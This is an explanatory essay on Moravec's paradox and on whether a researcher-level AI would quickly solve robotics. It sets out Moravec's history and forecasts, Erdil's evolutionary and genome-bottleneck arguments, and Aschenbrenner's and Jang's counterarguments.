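# Moravec's paradox as an argument that AI researchers would not quickly solve robotics

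## What Moravec observed and what it is now used to argue

Moravec's paradox is the observation that tasks people find hard, such as mathematics, have been easier for computers than tasks people find easy, such as seeing and walking. It is named after Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, who gave the observation its best-known wording in *Mind Children* (1988). Moravec wrote that computers could already play checkers and take intelligence tests at an adult level, but that it was very hard, and perhaps impossible, to give them "the skills of a one-year-old when it comes to ...". Rodney Brooks and Marvin Minsky, AI researchers at MIT, made similar observations in the 1980s.

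Moravec explained the pattern with the evolutionary argument that sensorimotor skill, the ability to perceive one's surroundings and control a body in them, is hard to engineer because natural selection has refined it for far longer than abstract reasoning. In his account, the large sensory and motor regions of the human brain hold about a billion years of experience of the physical world, while abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old and people are still rather bad at it. In *The Universal Robot* (1991), he also explained why this was surprising. Every human being and most animals can see and move well, so people regard the skill as ordinary, whereas reasoning looked impressive because until recently people had no competitor at it.

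In *The Society of Mind* (1986), Minsky argued that people are least aware of what their minds do best, so the skills hardest to reverse-engineer are the unconscious ones. A programmer can write down the steps of long division because she follows them deliberately, but not how she recognizes her sister's face. Moravec agreed. In a 1998 exchange on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, he faulted the founders of AI for capturing only the conscious surface of human thought, when most intuitive ability is unconscious and needs vast computing power and stored knowledge. The psychologist Steven Pinker wrote in *The Language Instinct* (1994) that the lesson of thirty-five years of AI research was that "the hard problems are easy and the easy problems are hard".

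People usually explain the paradox by both the evolutionary age of a skill and the fact that humans perform it unconsciously. The two explanations lead to the same prediction for a human programmer, but they can lead to different predictions when the designer is not human.

### The laboratory record

By 1965 programs could prove theorems in logic and geometry, solve calculus problems and play good checkers. Researchers then connected cameras and mechanical arms to their computers. In *Robots That Rove* (1984), Moravec recalled that these systems used larger programs and more powerful computers than those that had handled chess and calculus, but only sometimes, with luck, managed to find and grab a bright cubical block on a dark table. A good camera picture reaches the computer as about a million numbers, each giving the shade of one point, and nothing in the list marks where the block ends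 and the table begins.

Mobile robots had even more trouble. Shakey, which the research institute SRI built around 1970, took about an hour to find a block and a ramp in a simple scene. Moravec's robot at Stanford, the Cart, could steer by camera through a cluttered room, but it computed for about 15 minutes before each meter it moved. Crossing a large room took about five hours, as long as its batteries lasted. By 1991 Carnegie Mellon had produced two desk-sized computers that played chess at grandmaster level. Moravec noted that the best machine roboticists could offer for moving the pieces was complex and unreliable.

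Moravec had noticed the pattern well before 1988. In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1976), he listed seeing, hearing and common-sense reasoning as the hardest tasks to automate, and described them as the ones humans do most naturally. His explanation at the time was that the laboratories' computers were a hundred thousand to a million times too slow for the functions that people have special wiring for.

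By 1991 Moravec had combined this diagnosis with the appeal to evolution in a rough scale: an average computer was a million times more capable than a person at arithmetic, about equal in narrow reasoning such as chess, and a million times less capable at perception and movement. On this reading, the age of a skill matters because natural selection had time to develop a great deal of efficient circuitry for it, and a general-purpose computer needs enormous power to do the same work. The difficulty is then largely one of hardware, which was getting cheaper every year.

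### Why Moravec expected robots soon

Moravec was largely optimistic about robots, and he drew that optimism from evolution as well. A reader who knows only his sentence about the one-year-old might take him for a skeptic.

Moravec's 1976 essay *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE* starts from the fact that intelligence evolved more than once. Octopuses and squid have large brains and good eyes, yet their last common ancestor with vertebrates was something like a hydra, with a primitive net of nerves. Moravec describes a film in which an octopus worked out how to uncork a fishbowl containing a lobster. Crows and ravens perform mental feats using forebrain regions that mammals do not have. Whales, elephants and apes are further cases. Moravec reasoned that if blind selection had produced intelligence repeatedly, people should be able to build it "in short order".

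This rested on an argument about how much searching design requires. The number of possible assemblies grows exponentially with the number of parts, so neither evolution nor an engineer can search through all of them. Both have to work in stages, settling small subassemblies and then combining them. For example, if a design has 100 parts and each part can be of two kinds, a complete search covers 2^100 designs, or about 10^30. Ten stages of ten parts each take about 10 × 2^10 trials, roughly 10,000, plus some overall planning. The staged search will find a design, though one less efficient than the best possible. Moravec concluded in *Today's Computers* that if something evolved naturally, designing an equally good one cannot be impossibly difficult.

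Moravec compared AI with flight. Birds, bats and insects had shown that flight was possible, but inventors with weak engines still struggled terribly. With enough power, even a shingle will fly. After the first successes, people surpassed biological flight within a few decades. In this comparison, AI lacked computing power as the inventors had lacked engine power. Moravec estimated that the PDP-10, the standard computer in AI laboratories, fell short of the human nervous system by a factor of about a million. A million dollars would then buy about a thousand small machines of roughly that class. He expected prices to fall a thousandfold in ten years, so the same money would buy the equivalent of a million machines and close the gap. John McCarthy, his adviser at Stanford, doubted the conclusions in his *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE"* (1976), though he shared "the general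 optimism".

The weak step in the argument is from intelligent machines being possible to their arriving soon. The repeated evolution of intelligence is good evidence that it does not depend on a freak accident, but much weaker evidence of how long engineers will need, since each of those lineages had hundreds of millions of years. Moravec answered that human culture also works by trial, selection and recombination, but orders of magnitude faster.

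Moravec also based a research plan on evolution. In an appendix to his doctoral thesis, *Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation in the Real World by a Seeing Robot Rover* (1980), he observed that only animals that move have complex nervous systems. A moving animal constantly meets new situations, which favor general methods over specialized ones. He concluded that roving robots were the direct path to human-level machines, and that engineers should build perception and movement first, then add reasoning on top.

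### How the forecasts fared

In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), Moravec described how his predicted dates, mostly for computing power, had shifted. He published schedules for the robots themselves in *The Universal Robot* and again in Scientific American's *Rise of the Robots* (2008).

| Year of forecast | What Moravec expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1974 | Brain-level computing power in about ten years, given an effort on the scale of the Apollo program | Nobody funded such an effort |
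| Late 1970s | The same power in a supercomputer in about 20 years, given spending like that of the weapons laboratories | Supercomputers got there by the early 2000s, but robotics had no access to them |
| 1988 | Brain-level power in a $10,000 computer by about 2020 or 2030 | Roughly borne out for raw processing power |
| 1991 | General-purpose robots in 2000–2010, robots that learn in 2010–2020, robots that rehearse in simulation in 2020–2030, robots that reason like people in 2030–2040 | The general-purpose robots of the first decade did not appear |
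| 2008 | Robots that dust, deliver packages and take out the garbage by 2010; human-level robots by 2040 | The 2010 date passed without them; the 2040 date is still ahead |

One reviewer at the time, Poovan Murugesan, accused Moravec of "irresponsible optimism" over the dates, according to a record of his predictions at Elon University.

The earliest forecasts failed partly for lack of money. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), Moravec reported that general computing power grew a hundred thousandfold between 1960 and 1990, while the power available to a single AI program stayed near one million instructions per second. As funding shrank, laboratories kept their old machines or bought cheaper ones of about the same speed. His later hardware forecasts did well. By 1998 he put the brain at about 100 trillion instructions per second, scaling up from the retina, and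 expected cheap computers to reach that speed before 2030. In *Moravec's paradox and its implications* (2024), written for the research group Epoch AI, Ege Erdil estimates the brain at between 10^14 and 10^16 operations per second, about the raw power of one H100, an Nvidia chip for AI data centers released in 2022.

The robots Moravec predicted did not arrive when the chips did. His 1991 schedule had robots cleaning bathrooms, cooking gourmet meals from fresh ingredients and tuning up cars in the first decade of this century. In December 2025 the robotics company Physical Intelligence published *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics*, which describes its attempts at household challenges that included making a peanut butter sandwich, washing a greasy pan and using a key. Its robots succeeded on average 52% of the time. The company spent little effort on each task, usually under nine hours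 of data collection, so 52% is not an upper limit. But the results show that the field is still working on what Moravec had scheduled for before 2010.

Moravec's research plan put reasoning last, but reasoning came before the physical skills. Physical Intelligence points out that language models can solve problems at the gold-medal level of the International Mathematical Olympiad but cannot write down the answer with a pencil. Moravec's 1988 observation has therefore held up better than the research plan he attached to it.

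Moravec proposed a test of his view that greater computing power would be enough. If he was right, robots should match one animal after another as their processors grew more powerful. If he was wrong, he wrote in Scientific American, people would find skills that elude robots even after computers have the power to match a whole brain, and researchers would then have to find out what brains have that computers lack. Erdil estimates that computers now have that much power. It is too early to conclude that Moravec's view has failed the test, because chips this powerful are only a few years old and a learning program needs data as well as speed. But a shortage of processing power no longer explains the gap between robots and animals so easily, and Erdil looks for the explanation in the brain's algorithms. The modern use of the paradox depends on this shift. If hardware were the only obstacle,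 people could wait for prices to fall, but finding better designs takes research, so it matters who the researchers are.

### What robotics includes

"Robotics" covers problems that may differ a good deal in difficulty. Locomotion is moving the whole body by walking, running or climbing. Manipulation is changing the position or state of objects with arms, grippers or hands. Dexterity is manipulation that needs fine, fast and force-sensitive control, as in buttoning a shirt. Some chores combine locomotion and manipulation. For example, to get through a self-closing door, one of the tasks on Physical Intelligence's list, a robot has to hold the door open while moving through.

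A robot's policy is the program that turns its sensor readings into motor commands, and today it is usually a neural network. In imitation learning, engineers train the policy to copy recorded demonstrations. Many of these recordings come from teleoperation, in which a person controls a robot from a distance. The person steers the arms through a task while a computer stores the camera images and the movements. Companies also use teleoperation simply to get work done.

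In 1991 Moravec described something very like reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error against a score. He imagined a kitchen robot that keeps hitting its elbow while chopping beef for Stroganoff. After each collision, a "pain" program lowers the weight of the choices that led to it, and the robot gradually learns to use its other hand. In his account, a later model would learn by hitting a simulated elbow against a simulated cabinet before it started chopping.

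### The argument about AI researchers

Many people now use the paradox to make predictions about AI. In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan explains that this is appealing because, if the paradox holds, one can tell which AI capabilities will come next from how hard they are for people. He denies that the paradox has this predictive power.

Erdil expects AI to take over the abstract parts of mathematics and science, including AI research, before it takes over the work of car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons. If he has the order right, researcher-level AI will exist for a time before capable robots do. Researcher-level AI does the thinking part of scientific and engineering research as well as a strong human researcher. Some people expect this period to be short because such AI could work on robotics. The evolutionary argument that follows is used against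 that expectation.

1. Natural selection refined sensorimotor skill for hundreds of millions of years, and abstract reasoning only briefly.
2. The longer selection refined a skill, the harder it is to engineer that skill to human level.
3. The difficulty lies in the task, and not only in human designers.

Therefore a researcher-level AI would still find robotics hard.

Premise 1 is the least disputed, though time alone is a crude measure. Erdil points out that basic communication is also very old, yet computers far outdo people at it when measured by how much information they can exchange. He therefore requires both that a skill be old and that doing it better brought a large advantage in survival or reproduction. Seeing and moving meet both conditions. He thinks communication came under strong selection only with the rapid growth of human culture. The added condition makes the premise more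 plausible but harder to check, since nobody has a direct record of how strongly selection acted on a given skill.

The argument depends mostly on premise 2. The laboratory record supports it, since researchers got computers to play chess well decades before they got robots to handle the pieces. Evolution also had a long time and strong selection pressure to improve older skills, so it should have produced very good designs, which are hard to equal. But the laboratory record covers only a few tasks, and other causes could explain it. Physical Intelligence accepts the evolutionary explanation but thinks the paradox can be read as a statement about scarce data. The web is full of text, but almost nobody writes down how to move an arm while scrubbing a pan. If scarce data is the main cause, a skill's evolutionary age predicts how hard it is to automate only while recordings of such movements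 are missing.

The argument needs premise 3 because all the evidence for premise 2 comes from human engineers. Minsky's and Moravec's explanations differ on whether the difficulty would extend to other designers. If Minsky is right, sensorimotor skills are hard to build because people cannot write down the rules by introspection. That obstacle is specific to one kind of designer using one method, and it may matter little to a designer that trains policies on data. If Moravec is right, natural selection found a solution that is rare among all possible ones, and any designer, however well it reasons, has to find that solution or another as good.

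Even if all three premises are true, showing that robotics is hard would not establish how long it will take to solve. Moravec believed something close to premises 1 and 2 and still expected human-level robots by 2040. In *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* (2000), he compared the largest nervous systems in the fossil record with the memory of large computers since the Second World War. He found that computers had grown about as much in each decade as nervous systems had in each hundred million years, and inferred that engineers were repeating the evolution of mind at ten million times the original speed. Memory size is a poor measure of skill, but a long evolutionary history does not by itself imply that the engineering will take long. Moravec also expected machines to do increasingly more of the design work as they improved.

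The premises imply that AI will master robotics later than most other skills, but they don't establish how long a researcher-level AI would take to do it. It could take three years or thirty, depending on which parts of the work, such as building hardware or running robots in the physical world, would stay slow when the thinking speeds up.

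## The case that long-evolved skills will be hard for any designer

All the evidence that sensorimotor skill is hard to engineer comes from human engineers, so the evolutionary argument needs a separate reason to think that other designers would struggle too. Erdil gives the fullest version of such a reason in an essay for Epoch AI, where he argues from the sizes of brains and genomes rather than from the record of particular robots. Epoch AI's *What AI can currently do is not the story* contrasts this kind of reasoning with extrapolation from existing AI, which has misled forecasters before. In 2013, for example, Frey and Osborne expected computerization to depend on whether programmers could plan explicitly for every contingency, but generative AI later did many tasks that nobody had planned for in this way.

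### Old skills that mattered for survival

Erdil's two conditions are that a skill is old and that being better at it gave a large advantage in survival or reproduction. Age matters because natural selection is slow. Even when bacteria face an antibiotic in the laboratory, resistant ones can take hundreds of generations to become the majority. The advantage matters because selection won't improve a skill if clumsy and skillful animals leave the same number of offspring.

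Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, give a related idea a mathematical form. They treat selection as a process that stores information in a population's genes, and they prove a limit on how much it can store in one generation:

information gained ≤ k × N × C

N is the number of individuals, and C measures, in bits, how much fitness varies among them. The factor k is 1 for asexual species and 2 for sexual species in which selection acts on both parents. The limit accumulates over generations, so it is higher for older traits and for traits that affect fitness more. It also grows with population size, which Erdil leaves out, although it strengthens his case. In *A critique of pure learning* (2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador puts the number of animals whose nervous systems have been subject to selection in the quadrillions,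 over hundreds of millions of years. Modern humans have had a few hundred thousand years, or roughly ten thousand generations. The formula gives only a maximum, and the real gains may have been far smaller.

Perception and movement meet both conditions. In *The neural bases of vertebrate motor behaviour through the lens of evolution*, Suryanarayana, Robertson and Grillner (2022) call the need to move the primary driver of the vertebrate nervous system's evolution. They compare mammals with the lamprey, a jawless fish whose lineage split from ours about 560 million years ago. The networks in the spinal cord, hindbrain and midbrain that carry out basic movements are laid out almost identically in both. The same is true of the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain that help select the next action. According to *The Basal Ganglia Downstream Control of Action*, their basic circuit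 has stayed the same for 500 million years.

A circuit that has not changed for that long could also be evidence against Erdil's argument, which he admits assumes there were better designs left to find. If natural selection had reached the best design quickly, the remaining time would have added nothing. He takes AI's weak performance on these tasks as a sign, though not a decisive one, that the extra time did help. This reasoning is slightly circular, because the argument is supposed to explain that weak performance.

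The comparison with the lamprey supports him better. Since the two lines separated, the number of neurons has risen in practically every structure, and the range of movements has grown from swimming and feeding to a cheetah's sprint and a pianist's playing. Selection kept the basic plan and added to it. Some additions are fairly recent, so the rhythm that drives an animal forward is much older than the skill of buttoning a shirt. Lampreys have no limbs, and Suryanarayana and colleagues list fine motor control in the neocortex, the brain's folded outer layer, as an addition in primates.

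Research and mathematics meet neither condition. Both are new, and Erdil thinks natural selection probably never acted much on research ability. Zador adds that nobody has found a neurobiological principle in the human brain that is missing in a mouse. If none exists, abstract reasoning is a late extension of brain mechanisms that other mammals already had.

### What the genome can hold

Even for an old skill, evolution cannot have optimized the brain's individual connections, because the genome holds far too little information to specify them one by one. This limit is called the genome bottleneck. A human brain has about 100 billion neurons and 100 trillion (10^14) synapses, the connections between them. At one byte for the strength of each synapse, a complete list would fill 100 terabytes. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs. Each is one of four kinds and so carries two bits,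 for a total of 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. The list of connections is more than 130,000 times larger.

Erdil gives the size of the genome as 400 megabytes, without showing how he gets there. That is about half its size at two bits per base. Compression does not explain the difference, since *Data compression for sequencing data* describes a single genome stored at two bits per base as almost incompressible. The factor of two does not affect the argument. Erdil also says that human genomes compress to 4 megabytes, which matches a result by Christley and colleagues, who stored the genome of the biologist James Watson as a list of differences from a reference genome. The 4 megabyte figure therefore measures how much one person differs from another, and does not indicate how much information it takes to build a brain.

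Other ways of counting make the mismatch larger. Zador counts the bits needed to specify where each connection goes, leaving out its strength. Picking out one target among 10^11 neurons takes about 37 bits, so 10^14 connections need 3.7 × 10^15 bits. Much of the genome can also vary without harm. *8.2% of the Human Genome Is Constrained* estimates that selection currently preserves between 7.1% and 9.2% of it.

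| Quantity | Approximate size |
|---|---|
| Addresses of all the brain's connections | 460 terabytes |
| Strengths of the connections, at one byte each | 100 terabytes |
| Whole genome, at two bits per base pair | 750 megabytes |
| Part of the genome that selection preserves | 60 megabytes |
| One person's differences from a reference genome | 4 megabytes |

A very small brain can avoid the bottleneck. The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons and about 7,000 synapses, few enough for its genome to specify each one. A mammal's brain has too many connections for that, so its genome can only encode rules for growing the brain. Zador's simplest example is the rule that each neuron connects to its four nearest neighbors, which is enough to wire a grid of any size.

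Erdil concludes that natural selection shaped the brain's architecture, its learning algorithm and some basic instincts, and that experience during life sets the connections. He therefore considers evolution more like engineers choosing a neural network's design and training method than like the training itself, to which it is commonly compared. On this view, a researcher-level AI working on robots would be doing the kind of design work that evolution did, so the time evolution took seems relevant.

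Zador instead concludes from the same numbers that the brain's wiring rules themselves encode a great deal of skill. He notes that colts walk within hours of birth and spiders are born ready to hunt, too soon for learning to explain much. Deer mice reared by foster mothers of another species still dig burrows like those of their biological parents.

In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, Shuvaev, Lachi, Zador and colleagues (2024) tested whether a compact set of rules could encode innate ability. They trained a network to recognize handwritten digits, then trained a much smaller network to predict the strength of each connection in the large one. They rebuilt the large network from those predictions, trained it a little more, and repeated the cycle. With 322 times fewer numbers to store, the rebuilt network recognized 94% of new digits before any training of its own, compared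 with about 98% for a network trained in the ordinary way. With 1,038 times fewer, it recognized 79%. On small color photographs, a harder task, the rebuilt network reached 76% accuracy with 92-fold compression, compared with 89% for ordinary training. *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026) found that in networks with feedback connections, the compressed encoding also made the generated connections more robust to noise.

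Recognizing digits is very different from walking, and a real genome would have to compress a brain's connections far more severely. But the experiments qualify Erdil's picture. A genome too small to list those connections may still carry a working skill, so evolution may have left behind some knowledge as well as a good way of learning.

Because of the bottleneck, whatever evolution found fits into at most 750 megabytes, together with a cell and a womb that can read it. A designer therefore does not have to reproduce 100 terabytes by hand. But the information can still be hard to find even though it is compact, like the combination of a safe.

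### Why Erdil credits the brain with better algorithms

Erdil next estimates how much computing it takes to train a brain. Each synapse fires between 1 and 100 times per second on average, and he counts each firing as roughly one multiplication and addition, which gives his estimate of 10^14 to 10^16 operations per second. (The futurist Ray Kurzweil used a figure of about 10^16 in 1999.) A person turns 30 after about a billion seconds, so a brain takes 10^23 to 10^25 operations to reach full adulthood.

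This is not much computation for an AI company. If an H100 chip performs about 10^15 operations per second, 10,000 of them running at full speed would perform 10^24 operations in a little over a day.

Epoch AI attributes differences in performance between systems to three causes: computing power, data and algorithms. Erdil wrote in late 2024 that the leading AI systems already used at least as much computation as a brain and far more data. If their algorithms were as efficient as the brain's, they would outperform people at every task. They did not, so he inferred that the brain has better algorithms.

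Erdil does not think the brain has better algorithms for everything. A language model can read 50,000 words in ten seconds and then answer complicated questions about them, which no person can do. The brain's advantage should be greatest in perception and the control of movement, where natural selection acted longest and most strongly, and where the eyes, ears and rest of the body evolved to support it. Erdil can only guess at what these algorithms are. With 10^14 connections and so little training computation, the brain probably uses a small part of its network at any moment. It may also generate some of its own practice material and apply its effort selectively.

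This argument works by elimination, so it depends on counting computation and data correctly, and the count for data is doubtful. The AI systems that learn from far more data than a person are mostly language models. Robots have few recordings to learn from, and that shortage could explain part of their weakness even if their algorithms were as good as the brain's. Another problem is that Zador regards evolution itself as a kind of learning, in which the lives of countless ancestors supply the data and the genome passes on a summary. If their experience counts, a child does not learn to walk from a small amount of data. What Erdil calls a better algorithm may then be partly inherited knowledge about how bodies and objects behave. A designer could collect such knowledge from other sources, but someone would have to discover a better algorithm.

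### Why these skills look easy

Moravec thought people regard seeing and moving as ordinary because everyone can do them. Erdil adds that people judge how hard a task is by how far the best performers exceed the average, or by how far they themselves fall short of the best. He thinks people differ little at walking or picking up a cup because evolution has heavily optimized these skills. Nobody inherits a metabolism ten times as efficient as their neighbor's, but genes could easily make one mathematician ten times as productive as another.

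Tooby and Cosmides gave the biological basis for this earlier, in *On Universality and Uniqueness* (1990). They explain that selection uses up the variation it works on. When one version of a gene leads to more offspring, it spreads until everyone has it. People have two legs because of their genes, but genes explain none of the differences between people in the number of legs at birth, because almost everyone is born with two. The exception is a trait that is an advantage because it is rare, in which case variation persists. For example, if predators learn to look for the most common color of their prey, the rarer colors survive.

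Some measurements fit the pattern. In a standard test of finger dexterity, a person picks up nine pegs one at a time, puts them into holes and takes them out again. Healthy people take 15 to 20 seconds, according to *Quantification of the Upper Extremity Motor Functions of Stroke Patients*, so the slow ones need about a third longer than the fast ones. Scientific output varies much more. In *Estimates of the Continuously Publishing Core in the Scientific Workforce*, Ioannidis, Boyack and Klavans (2014) counted about 15 million scientists who published between 1996 and 2011. Fewer than 1% of them published every year, but they were authors on 41.7% of all papers and 87.1% of those with more than 1,000 citations.

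The two results are hard to compare, since funding, seniority and large laboratories all affect how much a scientist publishes. In the 1930s, the psychologist David Wechsler tried to put many abilities on one scale. For each ability, he took the second-highest and second-lowest values out of every 1,000 people and divided the higher by the lower. William Stephenson's 1936 review of Wechsler's *The Range of Human Capacities* lists some of the ratios: 1.04 for body temperature, 1.86 for pulse rate, 2.02 for the high jump, 2.30 for IQ and 3.81 for a hard learning task. The ratios rise with the complexity of the ability, as Erdil would expect, but the ratio for IQ is barely above that for the high jump. Stephenson objected that the mental ratios depend on the units. Scores on an intelligence test that his university gave to applicants ran from 50 to 400, and a longer test would have widened the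 range further.

Stuart Buck raised a related objection in the comments on a copy of Erdil's essay on the Effective Altruism Forum. He said that hardly anyone could reach the level of Olympic gymnasts or professional basketball players, however much they trained. Another reader replied that gymnastics and basketball are not old activities, and that walking and running are a fairer test. The fastest marathon took about two hours, and an ordinary 30-year-old could walk the distance in about nine, or 4.5 times as long. An ordinary chess player given 4.5 times as much time to think still would not beat a grandmaster. The reply is reasonable, but it makes the gap between ordinary and top performers harder to use as a sign, because someone first has to decide which modern activities count as old.

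Intelligence itself is a harder case. *The total burden of rare, non-synonymous exome genetic variants* reports that genes account for 50% to 80% of the differences in general intelligence among adults, and that higher intelligence is associated with better health, a lower death rate and higher social status. If selection favored intelligence, we would expect it to have used up this variation. Erdil could answer that there has been too little time. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* offers another explanation, which is that every generation brings new harmful mutations and selection removes them only gradually, so some variation persists however strong the selection is. Breaking a random part usually makes a machine worse, but that does not mean the machine was easy to design. Tooby and Cosmides likewise distinguish the design of an organ, which everyone shares, from its dimensions.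 Stomachs vary in size and acidity but are still products of long selection. Differences in chess ability might also be small variations in reasoning machinery that is old and well optimized.

Low variation is therefore better evidence than high variation. If people hardly differ at a task that clearly affects survival, selection has probably worked on it for a long time, whereas large differences could have several causes. Erdil treats variation as one signal among many, and only among people with equal amounts of training.

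### Which jobs Erdil expects to resist automation

Erdil therefore expects AI to automate a task earlier if evolution did little to optimize people for it, if people with equal training differ greatly at it, and if AI can train on far more data than a person sees in a lifetime. He expects the early tasks to include the abstract parts of research, software engineering, writing novels, and making music and digital art. He also includes much of high-level management, though he expects AI to make managers more productive rather than replace them, because good data are scarce and there are social and legal reasons to keep a human in the job.

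The work of mechanics, plumbers and surgeons is slower to automate because it demands perception and dexterity. Working in person is not enough to protect a job. Teachers and pharmacists usually have to be present, but Erdil does not think their jobs require complex sensorimotor skill. He predicts the order in which jobs will be automated but gives no dates.

Zador agreed in 2019 about which skills were harder, but disagreed about which ones AI had to acquire first. He thought the gap between a mouse and a person might be much smaller than the gap between AI and a mouse, and he proposed a mouse's intelligence as the nearer goal for AI. He also judged that AI could not then approach a four-year-old in language or reasoning. Language models have since made that judgment out of date without first acquiring a mouse's abilities, which fits Erdil's order.

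### Three meanings of "hard"

A researcher-level AI could write down the equations for a hand closing around a cup and read the whole robotics literature. But being good at reasoning would not give it any sensorimotor skill, just as knowing the physics of a bicycle does not keep anyone upright on one. Human roboticists, by contrast, have the skill but cannot explain it. How much trouble the AI's lack of skill would cause depends on what makes the skill hard to engineer, and "hard" can mean three different things in the evolutionary argument.

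People may be unaware of how they perform long-evolved skills, as Minsky argued. In *Software and Hardware for General Robots*, the roboticist Eric Jang (2020) describes a video of himself opening a packet of dates. In 36 seconds of footage, he counted about 14 motor and cognitive skills, such as judging how much force to apply, adjusting his grip when the packet slipped, and prying with his thumb knuckles when the seal would not open. He had noticed none of this until he watched the video frame by frame. Buck suggests that forgetting also plays a part, since nobody remembers the years they spent learning to walk and use their hands.

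A researcher-level AI could get around this obstacle by training a policy on data, but it could still divide up the work badly. Jang could not say how many separate grasps his video contained, and he doubts that engineers can get general manipulation by joining a "pick up" program to a dozen others. His colleagues at Google needed two to three years to build a system that grasps almost any object. At that pace, building thirteen more skills one after another would take 26 to 39 years. An AI that plans in verbal steps might also try to build manipulation one skill at a time.

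"Hard" can also mean that good solutions are rare and that evolution needed an enormous search to find them, as in Moravec's explanation. Any designer then has to test candidates faster than evolution did, copy the answer from a brain, or understand the problem well enough to skip most of the candidates. Copying has begun on a small scale. Zador mentions a project to map every synapse in a cubic millimeter of a mouse's visual cortex.

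A researcher-level AI would contribute most through understanding. Mutations are random, and as Tooby and Cosmides explain, evolution proceeds almost entirely by small changes that work without adjustments elsewhere. An engineer can change one part and everything connected to it at the same time. The number of animals that evolution went through is therefore probably far higher than the number of trials an engineer would need. But no one knows by how much, and an AI that still needed millions of trials would have to run them in simulation or on real robots.

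Finally, "hard" can mean that human performance is close to the best possible, so a machine must be excellent just to match it. People are so poor at arithmetic that even the computers of the 1950s could beat them. If human balance and grip are near the limit of what any body can do, machines will not beat people at them so easily. Erdil's argument does not depend on this claim, since it requires only that later designs were better than earlier ones. If the claim is true, a researcher-level AI might quickly reach moderate skill and then slow down as it neared the human level, because better research could not raise the physical limit.

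Even if matching human skills is hard, robots could still be useful. Zador compares AI with airplanes, which fly faster and higher than birds and carry far more, but cannot dive into the water to catch a fish. He concludes that a machine able to do everything people do must work on the same principles as a brain. A robot that unloads trucks does not need to do everything people do. It is also uncertain whether the human hand is close to the best possible design. Evolution had to start from a fin and improve it in small steps, with a working animal at every stage. A designer who can change the hand, its sensors and its policy together may find a good solution that evolution could not have reached.

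## The case that a researcher-level AI would soon solve robotics

Some forecasters expect AI systems to take over this design work. In *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner (2024) predicts that hundreds of millions of AI systems will be able to do AI research by the end of the decade. He thinks they would very likely work out how to make robots capable, so robotics would delay AI's effects on the physical world by a few years at most. His essay is mostly about the automation of AI research, but he discusses robots because people often object that even very intelligent AI would change little in the physical world while robots remain clumsy. He used to find that objection persuasive.

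### Robotics as a machine-learning problem

Aschenbrenner changed his mind because he came to think that robots' bodies were nearly good enough and that the missing part was the policy that controls them. The AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra also thinks robots' brains are the bottleneck. Robots can do a lot when people operate them remotely, which supports this view.

Aschenbrenner thinks robots need more inventive training methods than language models did, because recorded robot movements are scarce. Engineers can start with a model that already handles images and text, then train it further with synthetic data, simulation and reinforcement learning. This approach has produced vision-language-action models, which are neural networks that take camera images and an instruction in words and output robot movements.

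Many people were already working on these methods in 2024. If they have not succeeded by the time AI can do AI research, Aschenbrenner expects the AI to solve the remaining problems, because training a better policy is AI research. He allows a few years for this work, tests in the physical world, and building the first robots before robots can build factories themselves. This estimate is his own judgment, and he gives no calculation for it.

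Eric Jang was more optimistic still. In 2020 he doubted that engineers could achieve general manipulation by combining separately built skills. By 2024 he was leading AI at the robotics company 1X, where his team trained neural networks directly on recorded data, so a new skill needed new recordings but no new code. The people who made the recordings also trained the networks, and they quickly learned which recordings helped. Jang concluded that the hardware was ready and that researchers had published the necessary ideas over the previous ten years.

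Jang also compared the daily work of robotics and language-model engineers, who both struggle to store and search huge amounts of data, to tell when a model is likely to be wrong, and to get a model to improve from its own experience. He therefore expected general-purpose robots at about the same time as AI with general abilities on a computer, and thought they might arrive as suddenly as ChatGPT had seemed to. He had a commercial interest in this forecast. He also recognized an important difference between the fields. A program can rely on a file arriving intact, but a robot may not be able to detect whether it has actually flipped a light switch.

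Unlike Jang's forecast, Aschenbrenner's depends on automated researchers. It could still be right if Jang's is wrong, because Aschenbrenner claims only that AI would finish whatever people had left undone.

### What a much larger research effort could do

AI researchers would have advantages besides their number. A company could copy one that had already learned the job, so the copies would not need months of training. Aschenbrenner expects the copies to work at 10 or 100 times human speed, read every paper in the field and learn from each other's experiments. Thousands of them could look for ways to teach robots a task from a few demonstrations while thousands of others worked on touch sensors or on simulating cloth.

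Better learning algorithms would probably matter most. Erdil infers that the brain has better algorithms than AI and takes this as a reason to expect difficulty. Aschenbrenner makes nearly the same comparison but finds it encouraging. He argues that if a brain can learn from a tiny fraction of the data that AI needs, AI can improve a lot, and that current methods are so simple that researchers have probably missed most of the possible improvements. The two disagree about how much searching it would take to match the brain's algorithms. Aschenbrenner adds that people differ widely in intelligence although their brains have nearly the same design, so small changes can have large effects. This is weaker evidence about robotics than about reasoning, because people differ little in how well they walk or pick up a cup.

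AI researchers could also write better simulators. A simulated robot can practice much faster than a physical one, but a policy trained in simulation performs worse when it runs on a physical robot, a problem called the simulation-to-reality gap. If a robot keeps dropping wet plates that it held safely in simulation, an AI could compare the two sets of sensor readings, correct the simulated friction and train the policy again. In 2024 Jang still considered simulators too crude to model many physical events.

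A better algorithm might also learn more from existing data. Videos of people cooking and repairing things don't record how hard anyone pressed, but the algorithm might infer some of the missing forces. Other work could produce new kinds of data as a by-product. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a rough research note on how fast robots and factories could multiply, describes manual workers who wear phones with cameras and microphones so that an AI can advise them. Their recordings would ease the shortage of data on physical tasks.

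Forethought also expects robot bodies to change. Many early robots may be humanoid because most equipment is designed for human workers, but engineers could later redesign the robots and the equipment together. Successful robots would attract the money for this. Aschenbrenner observes that each tenfold increase in AI investment had so far earned enough to justify itself, and a robot that did even a few paid jobs well might start a similar cycle of returns and investment.

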